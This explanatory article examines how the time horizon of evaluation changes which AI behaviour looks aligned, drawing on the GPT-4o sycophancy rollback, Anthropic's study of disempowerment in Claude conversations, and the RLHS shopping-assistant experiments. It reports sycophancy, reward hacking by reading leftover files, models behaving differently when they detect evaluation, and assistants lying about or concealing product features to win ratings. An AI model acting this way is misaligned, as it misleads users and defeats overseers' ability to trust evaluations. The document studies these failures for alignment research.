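# How the time horizon of evaluation changes which AI behavior looks aligned

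## What an evaluation window is and how it can reverse a verdict

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. People judge whether a system is aligned by observing what it does and what follows, and at some point they have to stop observing. The evaluation window is the period whose events count in that judgement. It may cover one reply, one task or several months of use. Its length matters because some effects of a system's behavior appear later than others. Advice that pleases a user today can turn out badly in a month, while an assistant that declines to write a student's essay can annoy the student at first but help with the exam. Someone who judges the behavior at the end of the conversation can therefore reach the opposite verdict from someone who waits, even though both observed it correctly.

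### How people judge AI systems

People give immediate ratings at the end of an interaction, before they know its consequences. For example, a user presses a thumbs-up button, or a paid rater picks the better of two answers to a question. A hindsight rating is given to the same interaction by someone who has seen its real or simulated consequences.

Immediate ratings also shape the systems themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People cannot rate every output, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and its scores then guide the training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula. If the reward model scores two replies r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers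 the first is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The calculation reflects what happens to the user next week only if the rater thought about it when choosing.

AI agents carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering. Developers usually judge an agent at the end of an episode, which is one complete run of a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of the run) from the outcome (the state of the environment when the run ends). A flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database is more reliable than trusting the announcement, but the check still happens when the run ends, so it doesn't cover whether the traveller gets a seat on the plane.

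*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement taken after a system is at least partly in operation as monitoring. This evaluation window has no natural end. The report draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants, one of whom asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants raised the question of how often to monitor but did not settle it.

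### When, what and how far ahead

Evaluators choose both when to judge and what to measure, and they can change one without changing the other. A company can ask users whether they are satisfied or check whether a program runs, and it can do either one after a minute or after a month. Anthropic describes a booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked this as a failure, although the solution was better for the user. A longer window would not have corrected the grade, because the fault lay in what the test checked.

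Approval and outcomes also fail in different ways. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a system can win approval by producing whatever the rater rewards, but it can't flatter an outcome. It can exploit only the gap between the outcome and its measurement. Systems that seek approval typically fail through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support, as in the ChatGPT update of April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew. But the gap between an outcome and its measurement can also be wide, which leaves room for reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts at the same task.

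Asking for approval later does not by itself make the approval more accurate. *Alignment in Time* (2026) draws on psychological evidence that people overweight the most intense moments and the ending when they look back on an experience. A rating given at the end of a long session therefore does not weigh all parts of the session equally.

Another choice is the optimization horizon, which is how far into the future training pushes a system to increase its rewards. It depends partly on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step the reward lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that virtually all RLHF implementations set the factor to 1.0. This leaves future rewards undiscounted, but standard RLHF gives a single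 score for a whole response and no reward after it, so the horizon still ends with the response.

The optimization horizon can differ from the evaluation window. For example, a company can train a model on ratings of single replies and then follow the model's users for a year. (Whether an agent can acquire goals that extend beyond its training episodes is a separate question.) A horizon mismatch occurs when the evaluation window differs from the period over which the behavior's effects matter. Waiting longer would fix this but is often impractical, so evaluators look for a surrogate, which is an early measurement used in place of an outcome they have not yet observed.

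"Time horizon" also has a better-known, unrelated meaning in AI. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, publishes time horizons for leading models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines them by task length, measured by how long a human expert needs. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes faster. The figure describes the difficulty of the work a model can do, and a model with a long time horizon can still have been trained and judged only on the last minute of each task.

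### Two assistants and a crossover at four weeks

Suppose that assistant A gives its user a benefit of +5 today and then costs the user 0.5 in every following week, perhaps because its advice was pleasant to hear and slightly wrong. Assistant B gives +3 today and has no later effect. The numbers are invented, and the units do not matter as long as they are the same throughout. After n weeks the totals are

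A: 5 − 0.5n  B: 3

A is ahead as long as 5 − 0.5n > 3, which means n < 4.

| Window | Total for A | Total for B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today only | 5 | 3 | A |
| 2 weeks | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 | A |
| 4 weeks | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 8 weeks | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 | B |
| 12 weeks | 5 − 6 = −1 | 3 | B |

Nothing about either assistant changes from one row to the next. In an endless window A's losses grow without limit, unless later weeks count for less. With a weekly discount factor γ below 1, A's total becomes

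5 − 0.5(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 5 − 0.5 × γ / (1 − γ).

This exceeds 3 only if γ / (1 − γ) < 4, which means γ < 0.8. At γ = 0.7, A is worth about 3.8, which is more than B. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 0.5, which is much less than B.

A discount factor of 0.8 a week roughly halves the weight of a loss three weeks away and reduces the weight of a loss one year away to about a hundred-thousandth. Discounting this steep is easy to overlook when the steps are short, because a daily factor of 0.97 sounds mild but comes to about 0.81 a week. Discounting and a finite window can also act together. With γ = 0.9, A's lead lasts through week five, and B overtakes it in week six.

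In the same example, an early loss can serve as a surrogate for the long-run result. After one week A still leads by 4.5 to 3, so the total favors the wrong assistant, although the evaluator has already seen A lose 0.5. If the evaluator has good reason to expect that loss every week, they can predict the reversal without waiting for it. But A would stay ahead if the loss happened only once.

The reversal can also run the other way. Suppose a tutor withholds answers and makes students work problems out, so that a student loses 1 today to frustration but gains 0.5 in each later week. Another tutor hands over the answers, which gives the student +2 today and nothing afterwards. After n more weeks, the strict tutor's total is −1 + 0.5n, which exceeds 2 only after the sixth week. If the window never ends, the strict tutor wins when the weekly discount factor is above 6/7, about 0.86. An evaluator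 who collects ratings after the first lesson will pick the wrong tutor, and a developer who trains on those ratings will produce more tutors who hand over answers.

People already accept this pattern from other people. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of therapists who do not accept every story a client tells and mentors who do not praise every idea. But displeasing someone is not evidence of helping them later. Some tutors who withhold answers are simply unhelpful, and it is impossible to distinguish them from the good ones by a rating from the first lesson.

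### How a short window misleads

The outcome often comes later. Anderson and colleagues say that regret, progress toward goals, the state of a relationship and the accuracy of a person's beliefs may show only days or weeks after a conversation. Even correctness can take time to establish. Rao and colleagues cite research that found the correct answers needed to check a deployed system are often late, costly or unavailable.

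Small effects can also add up. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, so an evaluator who grades them one at a time will find no fault, but over several weeks the replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. Effects may accumulate across people too. Rao and colleagues raise the case of a harm spread so thinly over thousands of users that nobody could observe it in any one of them. To detect such harms, an evaluator needs to look across many users as well as over a longer period.

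Finally, the system may behave differently once the window closes. Researchers have found models that detect when they are being evaluated, and Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A longer window is a weak remedy, because a system that can tell it is being watched may behave well for as long as the evaluation lasts. The evaluator needs observations that the system cannot distinguish from normal use.

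### The charge of alignment myopia

In November 2026, six researchers at Google (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) extended the worry about short windows to the field as a whole. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and paying too little attention to longer-term consequences. They argue that current methods assume users' preferences in the moment are a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. They compare near-term value with long-term risk in four areas: thinking, social life, emotion, and identity and agency. For instance, AI can reduce mental effort now but risks weakening critical thinking later, and it can relieve loneliness but risks leading people to withdraw from others.

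The paper synthesizes earlier literature and reports no new experiment. Some of the studies it gathers followed people over time, including a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Others suggest that AI companions can instead improve the long-term well-being of people who already have moderate social networks. Denton and colleagues state that alignment methods are not the only cause of the risks they describe, and that it is hard to trace a late outcome to a particular model behavior because so much else happens in a person's life. The synthesis therefore makes a good case that early and late measures can diverge, but it cannot establish how much of the divergence comes from training on immediate ratings. That would require giving comparable users models that differ only in their training signal and following the users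 for months.

Recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on social media and video sites, provide useful evidence for designing evaluations. Early systems maximized clicks, views and likes. When platforms saw that these diverged from users' longer-term interests, they moved to longer-term measures, but mostly chose retention and continued engagement. The longer window did not make these good measures of users' interests, because a person who cannot stop scrolling scores well on both.

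Anderson and colleagues had made a similar case in August 2026, but they asked for less. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that users can choose and that developers optimize and evaluate for long-term well-being. Immediate preference can remain the target for summarizing, coding and retrieving information. For the new mode, they propose training signals that require different amounts of resources. Those that require the least are features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as an invitation to consider another person's perspective. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out requires more. Comparing whole conversations by their later results, such as how much users regretted them, requires the most.

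Anderson and colleagues also respond to the complaint that following people's lives is noisy and intrusive. They say follow-ups can be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimize for engagement, which affects long-run outcomes without anyone auditing it. The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result for the user. Anderson and colleagues concede that voluntary modes do not remove this problem entirely, since defaults and labels still steer people. Denton and colleagues face the same difficulty and also decline to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

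Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from eventual outcomes, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its users wished. If Transformers did severe harm decades later, judging the original system by its consequences would mean relabeling it as misaligned. Negligence law avoids this by judging an act on what was knowable at the time, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way, against targets fixed in advance. He adds that judging by consequences leaves the relevant time horizon unclear.

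This objection is strong against anyone who picks the window after seeing the results. With assistants A and B, a critic could defend either verdict by choosing a convenient week to end the evaluation. The objection has much less force against an evaluator who commits beforehand to measuring, say, users' regret after eight weeks, because an evaluator can choose a future outcome as the target in advance. Even then, a bad result at eight weeks shows only that the behavior failed the test. Whether the system or its developers could have known better on the first day is a separate question that requires evidence from that day.

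## Thumbs-up ratings at ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT and Claude both let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives their developers a huge number of immediate ratings. Both companies have published evidence about what these ratings reward. OpenAI's evidence comes from one update that test users liked but the company withdrew within days. Anthropic's comes from more than half a million rated conversations. In a few of them, the user had already found out how the assistant's advice turned out.

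### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI rolled out a new version of it on April 24 and 25, and users immediately complained of flattery. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

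Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then published two post-mortems. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model, besides complimenting users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

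According to the same document, OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals during reinforcement learning. These measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI often finds this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each of the update's changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

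An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 6 points and a flattering one 4, while the thumbs signal gives the candid reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the flattering reply wins when

4(1 − w) + 9w > 6(1 − w) + 5w,

which means w > 1/3. Below that share, the candid reply still wins and nobody comparing the two totals would notice a problem. Several changes that each take a little weight away from the primary signal can therefore pass their separate tests and still produce a flattering model together.

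OpenAI had relied on user preferences before this update. According to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that were trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked GPT-4o. Engineers kept using these choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

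### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of problems and conversations. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch tracked it.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

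Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI launched the model anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation is only partly convincing. Next-day return rates are a longer-term measure than thumbs-up clicks, and they also favored HH. But the expert testers noticed the problem just by talking to the model. Tracking the same measures for longer might have made OpenAI more confident in a bad model. A test that scored replies for flattery could have caught the problem before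 launch, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

It is also unclear whether anyone changed their mind. The A/B test averaged the reactions of a small sample of users, while the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users after the release. People who liked HH on the first day may have kept liking it. The update shows that ratings can differ from informed judgement, but it is weaker evidence that a person's rating reverses over time.

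Harms that take time to develop are harder to connect to HH, which was available for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The restored version attracted much less public anger than HH, but people used it for far longer.

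### What OpenAI has changed since

In the first post-mortem, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term user satisfaction would weigh heavily. In the second, it promised to change its launch process by adding sycophancy tests, letting some volunteers try models early, and treating behavioral problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not describe the new measures or report any results from them.

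OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o on fixed test conversations, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

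These are large improvements, and they address what went wrong in April. But these figures all describe the model's replies, so they don't show whether users were more satisfied or better off months later, which is what the first promise was about.

Users' preferences still influence the system through GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer a question. OpenAI continually trains the router on signals that include users' preferences and measured correctness. In the August post, OpenAI also says that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggests that ChatGPT is useful, and that spending less time in the product is often a good sign. HH did well on daily returns, so OpenAI has reason to distrust that measure alone. Even so, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new,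 safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

The Claude data come closer to showing what happens when users learn the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

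A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these results. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does.

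To preserve privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as routine coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining 110,000 from "none" to "severe" on their potential to distort the user's beliefs, values and actions. A conversation is severe for beliefs if the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, for example. It is severe for values if the user systematically hands moral judgments to the assistant, and for actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

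On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a grader who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

They also looked for signs that the potential for disempowerment had become real, which they call actualized disempowerment. For example, some users wrote that they had sent a message Claude drafted and "regretted it instantly".

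Sharma and colleagues needed a separate dataset to study ratings because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They sampled 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, of which 79.8% received a thumbs-up. The table combines their findings with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study. The first three rows give shares of all conversations in the December sample, and the last two compare rated conversations with the overall thumbs-up rate.

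| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Actualized | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Ratings, moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Ratings, actualized | Above average | Below average | Below average |

The potential was much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

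### When a rating can correct itself

A user who returns to a conversation, reports what happened and clicks thumbs-down has knowledge that other raters lack, so the click is close to a hindsight rating. This suggests that ratings can correct themselves if the consequences arrive and the user recognizes them as bad, connects them to the assistant and returns to report them.

A message to an ex-partner can meet these conditions within hours. The other person gets angry or blocks the sender, who remembers that the wording came from the AI. Several users who regretted such messages said they should have trusted their own intuition.

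False beliefs are different because they affect how the user interprets the consequences. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude confirmed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, and the user then took technical glitches and coincidences as further proof. Some users who came to hold such beliefs ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble. Most of them said they still held the beliefs instead of expressing regret. If asked again after a year, these users might well give another thumbs-up. To find the error, an evaluator would have to check the claims against the facts or ask someone else.

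Later research at Anthropic is consistent with this. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted on Simon Willison's blog, reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Few events could prove a spiritual claim wrong, so users have little reason to revise a favorable rating. The figures do not show that this is why Claude was more sycophantic about spirituality.

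Even when users do recognize a mistake, their ratings may be too rare to influence training. In the December sample, about 13,000 conversations had at least moderate potential to distort actions, and roughly 270 of them contained signs that this had happened, or about 2%. Suppose that 85% of users give such a conversation a thumbs-up if they have no regrets, and only 40% do so if they have. With regret in 2% of cases, the average is

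0.98 × 85% + 0.02 × 40% = 84.1%,

which is still above the overall rate of about 80%. The average would fall to 80% only if regret appeared in about 11% of these conversations. The two approval rates are invented, but they show how a small number of well-informed ratings can disappear among many uninformed ones. A developer would also need to work out which reply deserved the blame. The user may be rating the end of the conversation, dozens of exchanges after Claude wrote the message.

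### Reasons for caution

The contrast between actions and beliefs comes partly from how Sharma and colleagues defined their categories. They counted an action as actualized disempowerment only if the user had taken it because of the AI and also expressed regret or said that it did not reflect their own judgment. Someone who sent a message written by Claude and was happy with the result is not counted. They also required regret or a similar reaction for value judgments. For beliefs, the user only had to say they were now convinced of something false, and statements such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as evidence. Users who express regret naturally give low ratings, while users who thank the assistant give high ones. The researchers acknowledge that regret explains the lower ratings.

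The study therefore shows that people who regret acting on Claude's scripts sometimes express this through their ratings, but not that people who act on the scripts usually come to dislike them. The evidence on value judgments is weaker. The researchers found no actualized case in the December sample and, while developing their classifier, could not find any positive examples to check it against.

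Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic notes that the ratings probably overrepresent very good and very bad experiences. If people in emotional conversations are especially likely to click thumbs-up when pleased, conversations with disempowerment potential would look more popular than they are. Failed coding tasks may also lower the overall average and make these conversations look better by comparison, but the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area.

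Changes over time may explain some of the difference. The thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so conversations with such potential came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. The effect is probably small. If two-thirds of these conversations dated from April 2025 or later, the timing would raise their average thumbs-up rate by less than one percentage point.

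A single transcript also leaves out most of what happens afterwards. Someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude, and someone who acted on a false belief may not realize the mistake until months later. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their rates of actualized disempowerment a probable lower bound. Users with false beliefs gave high ratings at the time, but some may have changed their minds since.

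High ratings do not necessarily produce a model that disempowers people, either. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from increasingly large groups of replies. If the reward model favored disempowering answers, they should have become more common as the groups grew, but their frequency changed little. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that this reward model neither simply copied the preferences in the thumbs data nor reliably corrected them.

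Users may want to defer to the assistant, and this possibility is the hardest to rule out. Anthropic found that users usually asked for these answers, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom objected to them. Deferring to someone is not always a mistake, and Sharma and colleagues say their results could reflect a lasting human desire to do it. If a user would approve of deferring after thinking it over and seeing the results, the early rating was right and there is no horizon mismatch.

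Some users stayed attached to GPT-4o long after their first impression. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group begged Altman to keep the model when OpenAI was about to retire it in February 2026. Long-term satisfaction, the measure OpenAI had promised to emphasize, would presumably be very high in this group. But people who had tired of the model or regretted using it were unlikely to join the campaign, and satisfaction alone cannot distinguish someone the model helped from someone it misled. Trials that randomly assign people to more or less agreeable assistants can measure effects other than satisfaction. To find out how often a first rating changes, researchers would have to ask the same users again after the consequences were known, including those who had no complaint.

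## A shopping assistant rated before and after the purchase

A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution can rate a store's chatbot when the conversation ends and again after learning whether the television has it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings from 200 people. They also added the later rating to training through Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome before they give a rating.

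### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide time into two phases. The user talks to the assistant until time k and then acts on what they have heard. The user's utility comes entirely from the acting phase:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the user's action, and θ is the user's preferences, which the assistant does not know in advance. The function r gives the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor, and N is the number of steps, chosen to be large enough for the user to experience the consequences. A pleasant conversation adds to U only if it changes what the user does afterwards.

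When the conversation ends, the consequences still lie ahead, so an immediate rating has to rest on a forecast. Let EU(s, z) be the user's expected utility if the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. The foresight value averages this over the user's own beliefs:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's belief b(s | z).

The hindsight value averages the same quantity over the beliefs of a world model, which is a model that predicts what the world is like and how events turn out:

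hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's belief P(s).

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they buy. In the foresight value, it also determines what they believe about the product. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value by helping the user choose better or by making the user too optimistic about a bad choice, but unfounded optimism cannot raise the hindsight value.

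The incentive to mislead the customer is strongest when an honest assistant would have only bad news. In one test conversation, none of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while a model trained with RLHS told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues are concerned that raters mispredict the future. They separate this problem from one described in earlier theoretical work, in which raters reward deception because they cannot see everything the assistant did. The two problems overlap in the shopping experiments, since a television's resolution is already fixed during the conversation but the customer can't check it yet.

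### One television in numbers

For the experiments, the researchers replaced the general formula with a simple score they call true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase does not meet their requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

In another test conversation, the customer required 8K resolution and preferred the lowest price. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, with no resolution listed. The assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended B, saying "it still has an 8K resolution", and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with RLHS recommended C, and the customer bought that.

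| Purchase | Score if B lacks 8K | Score if B has 8K |
|---|---|---|
| A, $1,860 | 1438 / 1860 = 0.77 | 1010 / 1860 = 0.54 |
| B, $1,010 | −1 | 1 |
| C, $1,438 | 1 | 1010 / 1438 = 0.70 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that B has 8K. (This figure is invented.) The expected scores are then

B: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

C: 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91.

A customer who knows the odds buys C, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0.91. A customer who believes the false claim buys B, expecting a score of 1. The lie therefore raises the foresight value to 1 but lowers the hindsight value to −0.4. Raters who compare the two assistants before the outcome is known have a reason to prefer the one that lied. B would be the better choice only if the chance of 8K were above 87%.

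### How RLHS trains an assistant

Training on real purchases would be slow and would expose people to bad advice, so language models play the customer and supply the outcome. One round works as follows:

1. **Scenario.** The software picks one of ten product categories and creates three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature can be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant sees this information, while the customer sees at most the prices.
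2. **Interaction.** A simulated customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, has a requirement and asks the assistant about the options.
3. **Decision.** The customer reasons about the conversation and then buys A, B, C or nothing.
4. **Simulated outcome.** The world model, also Llama-3.1-70B, reveals how the decision turned out, for example whether the television has 8K.
5. **Rating.** The customer compares the service at two stores and picks the more satisfactory one.
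6. **Update.** The researchers train the assistant on many such choices, so that it produces more conversations like the preferred ones.

The comparison model went through the same process without step 4. For each kind of task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They updated the assistant with two standard methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO trains a reward model on the comparisons and then reinforces new replies that score well. DPO trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

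The amount of information customers get in step 4 can vary. With partial hindsight, they learn only some of the facts, as real shoppers do when they find out about the item they bought but not the others. With oracle hindsight, they learn everything. Most reported results use partial hindsight.

### Keeping the outcome independent of the conversation

RLHS requires that the assistant's claims not change the world model's predictions about the products' features, though they may change the customer's decision. If the world model is a language model, the researchers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Otherwise, the assistant's false claim that option B has 8K could lead the world model to predict that it does, and training would again reward the lie.

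The world model does not have to be accurate for this to work. Its errors do not depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to cause them. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own much smaller model, Llama-2-7B. After PPO training, average true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large world model and −0.71 with training on immediate ratings.

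The assistant could still learn to recommend option B if the world model incorrectly treated televisions with no listed resolution as usually having 8K, because simulated customers would then be happy with that choice. Independence removes a reason to deceive, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulation. The rater also still knows what happened in the conversation, so a charming assistant may get a better rating than a blunt one that led to the same purchase.

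The assistant can also influence which facts come to light. In one failure reported in the paper, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the RLHS-trained assistant said only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, the customer has no reason to complain, because A has the racks and nothing reveals that B was cheaper. The customer loses $180 without finding out, and the true utility is 770 / 950 = 0.81. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices.

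### What the theorem covers

An appendix to the paper proves a result about how much hindsight a rater needs. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between a minimum r_min and a maximum r_max, and that γ is below 1. Suppose a rater sees N steps of consequences from each of two assistants. The difference in utility over those steps then differs from the true, infinite-horizon difference by at most

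ε = γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

This is simply the largest amount that the unseen steps could contribute. The theorem adds an assumption about the rater, who must be "Boltzmann-rational". Such a rater usually prefers the better outcome but sometimes makes mistakes, and mistakes are more common when the outcomes are close. If D is the difference in value between two outcomes that started from the same information, the probability of preferring the first lies between

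σ(β(D − ε)) and σ(β(D + ε)),

where σ is the function that turns reward scores into probabilities in ordinary RLHF, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better outcome. As N grows, ε shrinks toward zero and the rater's choices approach those of someone who could see the whole future.

The bound can shrink slowly. With weekly steps, γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, β = 1 and D = 1, ε is still about 2.2 after 20 weeks, so the probability could be anywhere from 23% to 96%. After 50 weeks, ε is 0.09 and the range is 71% to 75%. These are worst cases. If a purchase succeeds or fails on a single hidden feature, one step of hindsight is enough.

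The theorem is about how far ahead the rater sees, and it assumes that what they see is correct. It therefore supports waiting longer or simulating further ahead. The claim that an inaccurate world model is good enough rests instead on the independence argument and the experiment with the smaller model.

### Results in training

The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tested them on 1,200 new scenarios. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. The table gives the final averages for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

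| Training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, RLHS | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, RLHS | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The two measures rank the assistants in opposite order. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would choose the assistant with a true utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, and it scores −1, so at least 71% of that assistant's customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. RLHS raised the average to 0.18, which is still modest. The best possible average is below 1, because when no product is suitable, a customer can score at most 0, by leaving.

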